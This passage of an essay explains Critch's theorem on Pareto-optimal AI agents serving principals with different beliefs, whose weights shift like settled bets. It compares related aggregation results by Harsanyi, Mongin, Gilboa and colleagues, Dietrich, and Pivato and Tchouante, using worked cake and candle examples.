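Whether outside options affect the implied weights depends on the shape of the frontier. In Wei Dai's example, the paperclip and staple parties were equally strong, so the Nash solution is the 50/50 lottery. Suppose instead that the paperclip AI would win a war with probability 0.5 and the staple AI with probability 0.1, and that otherwise the war destroys everything. Merging removes the 0.4 chance of destruction. The Nash solution divides that gain equally, so their chances become 0.7 and 0.3. The frontier is the same straight line as before, so the implied weights are ½ and ½ however strong either side is, and the difference in strength affects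 only the odds of the lottery.

Now suppose the AIs can share the universe, and each one's utility is the square root of its share, so the frontier is curved. With the same chances in a war, the Nash solution gives the stronger AI about 68% of the universe, and the implied weights are about 0.59 and 0.41. Here the weights reflect strength, and a merged agent that maximises the weighted sum will choose the agreed division without a lottery.

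### Threats and bluffs

Alice could also try to improve her position by making Bob's outside option worse. Suppose Bob is the one with the oven, so the outside options are 0 for Alice and 15 for Bob, and the Nash solution is (15, 22.5). Alice announces that she will smash his oven unless they reach a deal. If Bob believes her, his outside option falls to 0 and the solution becomes the split. Alice gains 5 and Bob loses 2.5, though she has contributed nothing except the threat.

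It hardly matters if carrying out the threat would hurt Alice too. Even if she would lose 20 by smashing the oven, as much as by losing half a cake, the split still maximizes the product of the gains. But Bob may then doubt that she would do it.

Nash excluded such cases by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without that person's consent, but nations and powerful AI systems can. If we calculate outside options from what the parties say they will do if talks fail, we reward whoever makes the most frightening threat.

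A better rule is to define the outside option as what each party would get if nobody acted in order to influence the bargain. If there were no robot to share, Alice would still bake her own cake but would have no reason to smash Bob's oven, so her own oven counts and the threat doesn't. If Bob holds to this rule and Alice knows it, she gains nothing by threatening him.

Applying the rule takes judgement. Suppose Alice's factory pollutes Bob's garden, and she would run it whether or not they were negotiating. If we set the zero at what they would do anyway, Bob has to pay Alice for a clean garden. But if we think Alice has no right to pollute, we should set Bob's zero at a clean garden, and she has to pay him to pollute it. So what the parties would do anyway isn't always the right baseline, and choosing the zero can mean deciding who has a right to what.

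It also doesn't stop people investing in outside options they don't want. Say an oven costs 1 unit of utility. Alice buys one, and her share of the deal rises from 20 to 22.5. Bob buys one for the same reason. Their outside options are now both 15, the solution returns to the original split, and each has wasted 1 unit. Two nations that each build a rival AI to strengthen their hand in talks about a shared one would be doing the same thing on a much larger and more dangerous scale.

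Exaggerating an outside option is easier than improving one, and Critch warns that a party may do so to win a higher weight. If Alice's outside option is worth nothing but she convinces Bob that she can get 20 alone, her expected utility rises from 20 to 25. If both claim more than 20, no feasible point satisfies both claims, and a robot that believes them will conclude that no deal is possible.

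People can also misreport their attitudes to risk. In Kıbrıs's example, a country negotiating to join the European Union must agree with the EU on a tariff between 0 and 1 that the country will charge on imports from the EU. If both sides' utilities are proportional to what they get, the Nash solution is a tariff of ½. If the country is more cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the solution falls to 1/3. A cautious party therefore gains by acting as if it weren't cautious, and when both sides do this they agree on ½ whatever their real attitudes are.

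Critch notes that the standard model assumes a clean separation between a machine and its surroundings. This assumption fails if others can copy or simulate the machine. He warns that without a better theory of how such a machine should make decisions, the parties may unwittingly give it a policy that leaves it open to extortion.

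## Principals who disagree about the facts: weights that move

So far Alice and Bob have wanted different things but agreed about what each policy would lead to. People who might share an AI system often disagree about that too. In its 2017 announcement *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch then worked, noted that AI developers differ widely in their beliefs about how hard it is to align an advanced system with anybody's goals. Developers who would refuse a simple compromise between their goals might accept a policy that accounts for their different beliefs.

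### The cake bet

In an example from Critch, the robot sees the cake before it decides who gets it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares what colour it is, and each knows what the other thinks.

If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice thinks she has a 90% chance of a whole cake, so she expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Bob expects 27 too, so they both prefer this policy to the split.

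Critch and Russell compare it to a bet on trivia. Alice and Bob might disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, although nothing they plan to do depends on the answer. If they bet $100 on it, whoever holds the money has to find out the year to know whom to pay. Similarly, the robot has to find out which of them is right to know who gets the cake.

Anyone with a single view about the colour will think this is a bad policy. Whatever the colour turns out to be, one person gets 30 and the other gets 0, when they could have had 20 each. So a robot with equal weights and its own opinion about the colour prefers to split the cake, and both owners expect to do better with a different robot.

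No choice of fixed weights helps. Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximises *r* times Alice's expected utility plus 1 − *r* times Bob's. The colour doesn't affect this sum, because their utilities depend only on who gets the cake. The thresholds are therefore still 1/3 and 2/3. Alice expects 0 if *r* is below 1/3, Bob expects 0 if it is above 2/3, and each expects 20 if it is in between.

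The ties at the thresholds need checking too, because a robot with fixed weights could smuggle in a bet by letting the colour break them. When *r* is exactly 1/3, for example, it could split a red cake and give Bob a green one. But it never gives Alice more than half, so she expects at most 20. When *r* is exactly 2/3, the same is true of Bob. In every case somebody expects at most 20 instead of 27. (The published proofs contain a small slip here. They say that at *r* = 1/3 Alice reaches 20 when the robot always gives the cake to Bob, but she reaches it when the robot always splits. The conclusion is unaffected.)

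### Why the robot can't have one opinion

If we give the robot a compromise between its owners' beliefs, each owner may expect to do worse than they would separately. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai 2008) gives an example. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which either AI could instead spend on something worth 2 units of utility, and the contents of the safe are worth 3. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. If they merge into one AI that averages their beliefs, the new AI gives each guess a 45% chance. Each guess is then worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units, less than the dollar, so the new AI tries neither. Both of the original AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

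If the robot gives both owners positive weight, it can't satisfy Pareto indifference with any single probability *p* that the cake is red, whether or not *p* is an average of theirs. Suppose we offer Bob a side bet, paid in biscuits that only he likes, in which he gains 9 units of utility if the cake is red and loses 1 if it is green. He thinks red has a 10% chance, so he expects 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 and is indifferent. Alice isn't affected. Pareto indifference then requires the robot to be indifferent too, which it is only if *p* is 10%. The same argument with a bet for Alice, paid in something only she likes, shows that *p* must also be 90%, which is impossible.

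Economists have long known that when everyone has exact probabilities and maximises expected utility, a group decision that respects unanimous preferences can give everyone positive weight only if they share the same beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), which restates this result, shows that the requirement is looser when beliefs are vaguer. If Alice thinks the chance of red is between 50% and 90%, and Bob thinks it is between 10% and 60%, the agent can serve both by using a probability between 50% and 60%, where their ranges overlap. The exact beliefs in Critch's example do not overlap.

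Critch therefore does without a single set of beliefs. He requires only that the policy be Pareto optimal when each principal judges it by their own beliefs, and works out how the agent must then act.

### The model

The cake example has only one observation and one decision. To cover an agent that runs for a long time, Critch uses a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. At each step the world is in some state that the agent can't see directly. The agent receives an observation, whose probability depends on the state, and then acts. The probability of each possible next state depends on the current state and the action. The process ends after a fixed number of steps.

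Each principal has a separate POMDP, which contains both their beliefs and their wishes. Alice's includes her probabilities for how the world starts, how it responds to actions and what the agent will observe in each state. It also includes her utility for each complete sequence of states, so she can care about the whole course of events, including their order. Bob's POMDP may differ in all these respects, and may even have different possible states. The two POMDPs need to share only the agent's possible actions, its possible observations and the number of steps, so that one policy can run in both.

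The agent remembers its whole *history*, which is everything it has observed and done so far, and its policy can depend on all of it.

### The theorem

The argument with the supporting line still works when beliefs differ, because a lottery between two policies still gives each principal the corresponding average of their own expected utilities. So a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it maximises

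w₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × E₂[U₂],

where E₁ is an expectation by Alice's beliefs and E₂ is one by Bob's. This tells us how to score a whole policy in advance. Critch's theorem describes what the agent does along the way. After a history *h*, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

w₁ × P₁(h) × E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ × P₂(h) × E₂[U₂ | h, a].

P₁(h) is the probability of the observations in *h* under Alice's original beliefs, given the agent's actions. She gets no credit for predicting those actions. E₁[U₁ | h, a] is the utility Alice would expect, after updating her beliefs on *h*, if the agent did *a* now and then followed the rest of the policy. Bob's terms are defined in the same way.

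In the cake bet with equal starting weights, suppose the robot sees a red cake. Giving it all to Alice scores ½ × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5. Splitting it scores ½ × 0.9 × 20 + ½ × 0.1 × 20 = 10, and giving it all to Bob scores ½ × 0.1 × 30 = 1.5. So the robot gives it all to Alice, just as it would if her weight had been 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. If the cake is green, the weights reverse and Bob gets it.

We can rescale the multipliers w₁P₁(h) and w₂P₂(h) to add up to 1 without changing which action scores highest. The rescaled multipliers are the agent's current weights. They start at w₁ and w₂, and after each observation they shift towards the principal who thought it more likely.

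### The proof: a coin toss that never happens

Suppose somebody tosses a biased coin before the agent starts and hides the result. With probability w₁ the coin puts the agent in Alice's world, which works exactly as Alice believes, and the agent's score is Alice's utility. Otherwise the agent is in Bob's world, which works as Bob believes, and its score is Bob's utility.

Before the agent observes anything, its expected score from a policy is w₁ times what Alice expects from that policy plus w₂ times what Bob expects. So the Pareto-optimal policies for Alice and Bob are exactly the best policies for a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed.

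**Step 2: the best policy is best at every point.** After every history with positive probability, the best policy must maximise the expected score given what the agent has learned. Otherwise we could replace that part of the policy and raise the expected score of the whole. This is Richard Bellman's principle of optimality.

**Step 3: the agent learns about the coin.** Observations that are likely in Alice's world and unlikely in Bob's are evidence that the coin put the agent in Alice's. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Alice's world after history *h* is

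w₁P₁(h) / (w₁P₁(h) + w₂P₂(h)).

The expected score is this probability times E₁[U₁ | h, a], plus the probability of Bob's world times E₂[U₂ | h, a]. Multiplying through by w₁P₁(h) + w₂P₂(h), which doesn't depend on *a*, gives the formula in the theorem. (If something happens that both Alice and Bob considered impossible, the formula is zero for every action and the agent may do anything.)

The proof works the same way for more principals, with one world for each. It is also a reply to Dai, who concluded from the safe example that standard Bayesian rationality doesn't suit an AI that represents a group. Critch's agent is an ordinary Bayesian expected-utility maximiser, but its beliefs are about which of two made-up worlds it is in. We therefore can't separate its opinion about the facts from its opinion about whose utility to serve. The agent would pay to try both combinations, because it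 judges each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it.

Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which Alice and Bob have the same beliefs. P₁(h) then always equals P₂(h), so the factor cancels and the weights never move. Both expectations also use the same probabilities, so the agent maximises the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂.

The weights also don't change if Alice and Bob agree about everything the agent will observe and disagree only about things it won't. Their disagreement can still affect what the agent does, because it calculates each person's expected utility from that person's beliefs.

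### How far the weights move

Weaker disagreements may have no effect on the decision. Suppose the cake comes with a candle on it. Alice thinks the candle is red with probability 0.6, Bob thinks 0.4, and they start with equal weights. If the candle is red, Alice's weight rises to

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6,

which is below the threshold of 2/3, so the robot still splits the cake. This is what both of them want. A bet on the candle would give each a 60% chance of a whole cake, which is worth 18, and the split is worth 20.

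Now consider two candles whose colours Alice and Bob both think are independent. If both are red, Alice's weight rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69, and the robot gives her the whole cake. If both are green, it gives Bob the whole cake. If there is one of each, the weights return to ½ and the robot splits the cake. Alice thinks these three cases have probabilities 0.36, 0.16 and 0.48, so she expects 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4, slightly more than the 20 she would get from a split. Bob also expects 20.4 by his own beliefs.

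Each red candle multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and each green one divides it by 1.5. After 12 reds and 8 greens, her weight is about 0.84. After 60 reds and 40 greens, the proportion she predicted, it is about 0.9997. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch described such an agent as settling a small bet between its principals at every step. An agent that observes a lot can therefore end up serving one principal almost exclusively, even if its principals disagreed only mildly at the start.

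If half of the candles are really red, neither Alice nor Bob is closer to the truth, and their weights wander at random. Given enough candles, the weights will pass the thresholds in both directions again and again.

Multiplying the weights by the probabilities themselves is the only rule that always makes the robot's decision match what its owners wanted beforehand. In the example with 90% beliefs about the cake's colour, if half a cake is worth 25 to each person, both prefer the bet, which is worth 27. If we multiplied the weights by the square roots of the probabilities, a red cake would raise Alice's weight only to 0.75. Giving her the whole cake would then score 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, less than the 25 for a split, so the robot would split the cake. If half a cake is worth 28, both prefer the split, but a robot that multiplied the weights by the squares of the probabilities would raise Alice's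 weight to about 0.99 when the cake is red and give her all of it.

### Two ways to read it

Critch's main interpretation is that the agent settles bets. If Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't, Alice can ask for more influence if they appear and offer Bob more if they don't. If their weights start equal, hers would rise to about 0.82 in the first case and fall to 0.11 in the second. The agent's policy isn't Pareto optimal as long as it could arrange another bet that both of them would welcome. The forum post *Complete Class* jokingly calls the result "Critch's Futarchy theorem", after futarchy, a proposal to make policy through betting markets. It adds that Critch's version is more extreme, because the principals bet their votes instead of money.

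In the other interpretation, the agent acts as if the imaginary coin were a real hidden fact that determines both how the world works and which utility function is correct. Philosophers usually regard this as a confusion, since what is true and what we ought to want are different kinds of question. Critch points out that many people nevertheless feel that moral questions have right answers which we can discover by observing the world. He suggests that they may be acting, roughly, like an agent that serves several outlooks. For example, someone might be torn between two views. One is that people work hard only under pressure and ought to earn whatever they get. The other is that people do well when they are secure and ought to have security. If this person sees a colleague flourish after getting a permanent job, the second view's factual claim gains support, and its moral claim gains influence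 too. This could feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

The theorem gives no evidence that people's minds work like this, appealing as the story is, and it doesn't justify the inference. The permanent job is some evidence about how people behave, but the value gains influence only because it was paired with a belief about that behavior.

### The experiment

Desai and colleagues built a small agent of this kind to watch the weights move. They modified FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid by moving north, south, east or west. In one version, the grid is slippery and each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square, while in the other every move works.

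Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach one square, goal 1, and was certain that the ground wasn't slippery. Principal 2 wanted it to reach another square, goal 2, and believed that the ground was slippery. The agent began with weight w₁ on Principal 1 (the paper gives no number for w₁) and used a standard planning method to find the best move for each position and each value of the weights.

On ground that wasn't slippery, the agent first headed for goal 2 in the top right corner. Each successful move multiplied the probability of the history under Principal 2's beliefs by about 0.8. After eight successes that probability was roughly 0.17, while Principal 1's was still 1. At the ninth frame the agent turned downward, towards goal 1. On slippery ground, the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so Principal 1's weight immediately fell to zero and the agent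 went to goal 2.

The second run shows that a principal who is completely certain can lose all weight. If Principal 1 had allowed even a 1% chance of slipping, one slip would have cut the ratio of the weights by a factor of 20, and later successes could have slowly restored it. A weight of zero can't recover, because each update only multiplies it.

Desai and colleagues also wanted to know when the losing principal would realise what was happening, since that principal might then be tempted to end the cooperation. At each point along the two routes, they ran 100 simulations of the future under that principal's beliefs. On firm ground, Principal 2 thought the agent had a good chance of reaching goal 2 until the ninth frame, when the estimate dropped sharply. This makes sense because Principal 2 expected the agent to slip on one move in five, and a single slip would have made it serve Principal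 2 from then on. On slippery ground, Principal 1 lost hope at the first move.

The experiment confirms that an agent built from the formula follows the formula, but it doesn't test whether real people would accept such an agent. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, one reviewer asked for more experiments, including some in which the agent can't see the true state, since the theorem is about such cases and the agent on the grid always knows where it is. Another called the paper "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fair result to an unfair one that is Pareto optimal. This reviewer also thought people may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough. A third pointed out that the work isn't really reinforcement learning, because the agent calculates its actions from models it already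 has and doesn't learn from rewards.

The cake bet favours neither principal in advance, as both expect 27. It is harder to say whether it is fair to leave Bob with nothing because he was wrong about a colour.

### What the theorem assumes

Critch assumes that the principals have *common knowledge* of the policy and of each other's beliefs, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. He also assumes that their disagreement has settled, so that neither wants to change their mind after learning what the other thinks. Without these assumptions, if Alice thinks the cake will be red and Bob is eager to bet on green, she should wonder whether he knows something she doesn't.

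The economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities and later have common knowledge of each other's current beliefs about something, those beliefs must be the same, even if they have seen different evidence. So Alice and Bob can satisfy Critch's assumptions and still disagree only if they started from different probabilities. Critch told Filan that he thinks this is normal, because people differ in their genes, culture and education.

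Critch was much more doubtful that people ever have common knowledge of a disagreement. Suppose two people argue about whether we should have privacy from AI systems, and trace their dispute to different predictions about whether people without it will become distressed. They may go home satisfied and never find out that they mean different things by "distressed". In his experience, people who talk for long enough can always uncover some confusion or difference in information. He was criticising the assumptions of Aumann's theorem, but the criticism also applies to his own theorem, which requires common knowledge too.

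The principals must also choose the policy in advance and stick to it. Once the robot has seen a green cake, Alice has lost her bet. She would now prefer a split, and if she can bake a cake of her own worth 15, she would rather leave. Critch and Russell note that a contract with built-in bets can help a negotiation succeed only if the parties remain willing to honour it after the bets are settled.

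The model also includes the principals only as sources of beliefs and utilities, so they can't act after the agent starts, although real owners could. Alice could dye the cake red before the robot sees it, and the robot would conclude that her beliefs were accurate and give her the cake. Any agent whose weights depend on what it observes gives its owners a motive to interfere with the observations.

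Finally, the principals have to be ideal Bayesians, who change their beliefs only when they observe something. People also change their minds by thinking, for example when they imagine themselves in someone else's position and realise they have been unfair. Critch told Filan that leaving this out is a major shortcoming.

### Misstating beliefs

The agent needs to know what its principals believe, and they might not tell it the truth. The scheme gives them some incentive to be honest, since a principal gains influence by supplying a model that explains the observations well, and one of the NeurIPS reviewers thought this removes the problem. If Alice wanted to maximise the expected *logarithm* of the ratio between her weight and Bob's, she would do best to report exactly what she believes. But she wants cake, so she might still gain by misreporting.

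Suppose Bob honestly reports a 10% chance of red, and Alice, who knows this, claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83 and she gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36, which is just high enough that the robot splits the cake. By her real beliefs she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, instead of the 27 she would expect if she reported honestly, and Bob expects 18. Alice gets better odds by hiding her confidence. If Bob does the same, both claim even chances, the weights never move and the robot always splits the cake. Each of them then gets 20, and they lose the whole benefit of the bet.

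Critch mentions another kind of misreporting, in which principals exaggerate how much the agent's decisions will affect them. The agent calculates Alice's expected utility from her own beliefs, so she could claim to believe that going without cake will make her seriously ill in twenty years. If the agent will never observe whether this is true, the claim can't lower her weight. The scheme penalises false statements only when they lead to wrong predictions about what the agent will observe.

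### Trading information for influence

Suppose Bob is confident because he called the baker. Alice doesn't know about the call, but she would agree with him if he told her what the baker said. He won't want to tell her unless he gets something in return. If he keeps quiet, they make the bet and he expects 27. If he tells her, they both think the cake is probably green, so they have no reason to bet, and equal weights give them 20 each.

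But the bet is worth only 0.1 × 30 = 3 to Alice by the beliefs she would hold after hearing from Bob. Both would do better if Bob told her what he knows and she let her weight fall from 1/2 to 1/3 in return. At that weight, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob score equally, so the robot may choose either. If it gives Bob the whole cake three times in four and otherwise splits it, Alice expects 5 and Bob expects 27.5.

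Critch proposes trades of this kind as a supplement to the theorem, but says that how to arrange them is an open problem. Alice can't tell what the information is worth until she has heard it, and Bob's offer to sell it already reveals something. Critch suggests one approach in which each principal states what they would believe as a function of what the other believes, and then a pair of beliefs is sought that is consistent with both statements. If there are several such pairs, somebody has to choose between them.

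Sharing everything from the start would be simpler, and Critch told Filan he'd like to see mechanisms that give all principals of a powerful AI system the same information. He also said he doesn't recommend using the formula as it stands. He worries that people will agree to it because it looks good according to their own beliefs, and that those whose beliefs are wrong will then lose badly.

### The starting weights

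The theorem holds "for some pair of weights", so every choice of w₁ and w₂ leads to a Pareto-optimal policy. We can work out what each one does in the original cake bet, with 90% beliefs on both sides:

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 0.05 to 0.18 | split | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
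| 0.18 to 0.82 | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 0.82 to 0.95 | all to Alice | split | 29 | 18 |
| above 0.95 | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The ways of choosing fixed weights also apply to starting weights, which still depend on the units of utility. The Nash solution still works if each party calculates their gain using their own beliefs. When Alice has an oven and can get 15 alone, the gains from the bet are 12 for her and 27 for Bob. No other point has a larger product of gains, and the implied starting weights are about 0.69 for Alice and 0.31 for Bob. The oven moved the robot away from always splitting the cake when there was no bet, but it doesn't change the robot's choice here, because 0.69 is well within the range in the middle row of the table.

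How long the starting weights matter depends on how much the principals disagree about what the agent will see. In the candle example, raising Alice's starting weight from 0.5 to 0.9 has the same effect as between five and six extra red candles. After hundreds of candles, the robot's observations will therefore outweigh whatever starting weights the principals negotiated, provided that one of them predicts the candles better than the other. If they agree about everything the agent will observe, the starting weights never change.

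## Should accurate beliefs earn a principal more influence?

The theorem on moving weights is about policies that are Pareto optimal when each principal judges them by their own beliefs. Economists call this the *ex ante* standard. An *ex post* standard judges a policy by what actually happens, or by one shared set of beliefs. The two standards can conflict when Alice and Bob disagree about the cake.

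Suppose the cake is actually red half the time. If the robot gives red cakes to Alice and green ones to Bob, each gets 30 half the time, or 15 on average. If it always splits the cake, each gets 20. Both expected 27 from the bet, but both would have done better without it.

The bet can't be good for both Alice and Bob at any odds. If the cake is red with probability *q*, Alice gets 30*q* on average and Bob gets 30(1 − *q*). Alice does better than 20 only if *q* is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. So they agreed to the bet only because at least one of them was wrong about *q*.

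### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give another example, in which two men can fight a duel or back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A man who thinks he will win with probability *p* expects *p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 5 from the duel, so he wants to fight if *p* is above 5/6. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects 0.1 and both want the duel. But if they had the same belief about who would win, whatever it was, their expected utilities would add up to −4, so at least one would back down.

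The men disagree about which outcome is better and about which is likelier, and these disagreements cancel out. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). He imagines a proposed bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others want it because they think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses, so the bridge will make life more convenient without threatening their traditions. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people agree to it. Mongin thinks the organisation shouldn't count their agreement as a reason to build it.

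He argues that an outsider who wants to act on people's behalf needs a reason to prefer one option, and that people's preference for it isn't enough. The outsider has to look at why they prefer it. If their reasons agree, the outsider can adopt them, but if the reasons contradict each other, the outsider can't adopt them all and has no basis for choosing between them. This can happen even when everyone is rational and has sensible reasons.

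Someone could object that Alice and Bob own the robot, and that people may bet their own cake. I agree, and neither paper denies it. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place. Mongin distinguishes what people prefer from what they decide, and a unanimous decision can be legitimate even if people voted for it for different reasons. So Alice and Bob may build a robot that bets, but we can't recommend it to them on the ground that it will make them both better off.

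### Mongin's impossibility theorem

In 1995 Mongin proved that, in general, an agent can't respect every unanimous preference, spurious or not, and still have ordinary beliefs of its own. He assumed that the principals and the agent all maximise expected utility, each with one set of probabilities and one utility function, and that the principals disagree enough about both. If the agent must prefer whatever every principal strictly prefers, it must copy one principal's beliefs or goals. If it must satisfy strong Pareto, no such agent exists.

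The bets paid in biscuits showed that a robot with one set of beliefs can't satisfy Pareto indifference while giving both owners positive weight, as strong Pareto requires. The weaker condition applies only when both owners strictly prefer one option to another, but we can make each bet slightly favourable to the person who takes it and give the other person a small amount of something they like. Both then strictly prefer the package to nothing, however small the extras are, so the robot must still share the beliefs of anyone to whom it gives weight. Because the owners' beliefs differ, it has to ignore one owner and serve the other, using the beliefs of the one it serves.

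Mongin reports that most writers respond by keeping the agent consistent and giving up ex ante Pareto. Critch does the opposite. His agent avoids the theorem because its utility function depends on which imaginary world it is in, and Mongin's assumptions rule this out. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* attributes such impossibility results, including later ones for people with vague beliefs, to spurious unanimity. This suggests a compromise in which the agent respects people's agreement only when it isn't spurious.

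### Respecting agreement only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues require the agent to be indifferent between two options when all the principals are, but only if the principals agree on the probabilities involved, as with bets on a fair coin. They prove that an agent meets this requirement if and only if its utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions (plus a constant) and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the principals' probabilities. The weights on beliefs add up to 1, and ruling out negative weights requires further conditions.

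Harsanyi's theorem gives the first half. The second half is more surprising, because the condition doesn't cover events that the principals disagree about. The proof starts with an event to which every principal gives probability ½. Suppose the agent thinks the event is likelier than that, and prefers outcome X to outcome Y. One option gives X if the event happens and Y otherwise, and another does the reverse. Every principal is indifferent between these options, but the agent prefers the first, which violates the condition. So the agent must also give the event probability ½. From this, Gilboa and colleagues show that the agent's probability for any event depends only on the principals' probabilities for it. Averaging the principals' probabilities for two events also averages the agent's, as in the second step of Harsanyi's proof, and the weighted sum follows.

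The agent now has two sets of weights, one for goals and one for beliefs. If Bob is the better forecaster, he can have 0.9 of the weight on beliefs and only half the weight on goals. With equal weights on goals, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. By their own beliefs, Alice and Bob each expect 7 less from the split than from the bet. Like Dai's two AIs with the safe, principals who expect less from a shared agent may refuse to share one.

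The weights on beliefs change as the agent learns. In the candle example, Alice thinks each candle is red with probability 0.6 and Bob thinks 0.4. A robot that starts with equal weights on their beliefs gives the first candle an even chance of being red. After 60 red candles and 40 green ones, Bayes' rule has raised its weight on Alice's beliefs to 0.9997, by the same calculation as in Critch's theorem, and it thinks the next candle will be red with probability 0.6. But its weights on their goals are still equal, so it can trust the better forecaster about candles without giving her more cake.

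### Which average of beliefs?

A weighted average can be a bad way to combine beliefs when people know different things. In an example from Mongin, Alice and Bob each draw a ball from an urn, look at it privately and put it back. The urn's balls are 10% white, and the rest are black. We ask each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them (none or two). Both have drawn white, so each answers 10%, the chance that the other's ball is also white. Every weighted average of their answers is 10%. But anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls are white, so the number is certainly even.

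In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2024), Pivato and Tchouante use this kind of case, called *complementary ignorance*, to argue against the remedy of Gilboa and colleagues. Alice and Bob agree about the probability, so under that remedy the agent has to respect their shared wish to bet against an even number, although they are certain to lose.

Franz Dietrich proved a similar theorem in 2021 in which the agent still adds up the principals' utilities but takes a *geometric* average of their beliefs. For each possible state of the world, we raise each principal's probability to the power of that principal's weight and multiply the results. Then we rescale the products so that they add up to 1. In the urn example, Alice is sure her own ball is white, so she gives probability zero to every case in which it is black, and Bob does the same for his. The product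 is zero unless both balls are white, so the geometric average correctly gives that case probability 1.

Dietrich's rule also gives the same result whether we combine beliefs before or after an observation, unlike the ordinary average with fixed weights. If we average Alice's and Bob's beliefs about the candles and then see a red one, the probability that the next one is red rises to 0.52. If they each see the red candle before we average their beliefs, the probability is 0.5.

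However, a robot with geometric beliefs never learns whether to trust Alice or Bob. With equal weights, red and green both get a product of √(0.6 × 0.4), so the robot gives each candle a 50% chance of being red, even after 60 reds and 40 greens. The robot must also treat as impossible anything that any principal with positive weight considers impossible. This is useful when that principal has seen a ball, but harmful when the principal is merely dogmatic, like the one in Desai and colleagues' experiment who was certain that the ground wasn't slippery.

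The robot could instead use its own estimates. In the comments on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, one reply suggests that a capable AI would have more accurate probabilities than everyone else. The Pareto condition could then refer to what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI did. It would no longer favour the colour bet, since no single probability makes the bet attractive to both sides. One commenter was unsure, because the answer depends on what prior probabilities are and whether people share them. Another thought that "accurate probability" makes sense only for things like dice.

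I think the suggestion works well for candles, where the evidence soon outweighs whatever the robot believed at the start. It works less well for questions the robot can't check, because its starting probabilities then determine the outcome, and whoever chose them has taken a side.

After 60 red candles and 40 green ones, with equal weights at the start, the proposals give:

| Agent | Alice's weight on goals | Chance that the next candle is red |
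|---|---|---|
| moving weights | 0.9997 | 0.6 when judging Alice's utility, 0.4 when judging Bob's |
| ordinary average of beliefs | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| geometric average of beliefs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| its own estimate, starting with every proportion of reds equally likely | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Pivato and Tchouante think that one theorem shouldn't settle both weights and beliefs, because weighing people's interests is an ethical problem and forming beliefs is a problem about evidence. They therefore prove two theorems. The first uses gambles whose probabilities almost everyone will agree on, even if no objective probabilities exist. Alice and Bob may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but if we measure it precisely enough, both will think that a digit many decimal places out is about equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. If the agent never goes against people's unanimous preferences about such gambles,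 then under mild conditions its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, but its beliefs can be anything.

The second theorem concerns gambles between two outcomes that everybody ranks in the same order. If the agent respects unanimous preferences about these gambles, its beliefs must be a weighted average of the principals' beliefs, but its goals can be anything. We can accept the first theorem's condition without accepting the second's. The agent then still maximises a weighted sum, and we are free to give it a geometric average of the principals' beliefs or its own estimates, though we need some other reason to choose between them.

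### Allowing trades but not bets

We could also let principals act on their own beliefs and block only the deals that depend on contradictory beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose that a change counts as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs and there is some single belief under which they would all prefer it, even if nobody holds that belief.

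The colour bet fails the second test because Alice needs the probability of red to be above 2/3 and Bob needs it to be below 1/3. Having Dai's two AIs each try a combination on the safe fails too, because each needs its own combination to have a probability above 2/3 of being right.

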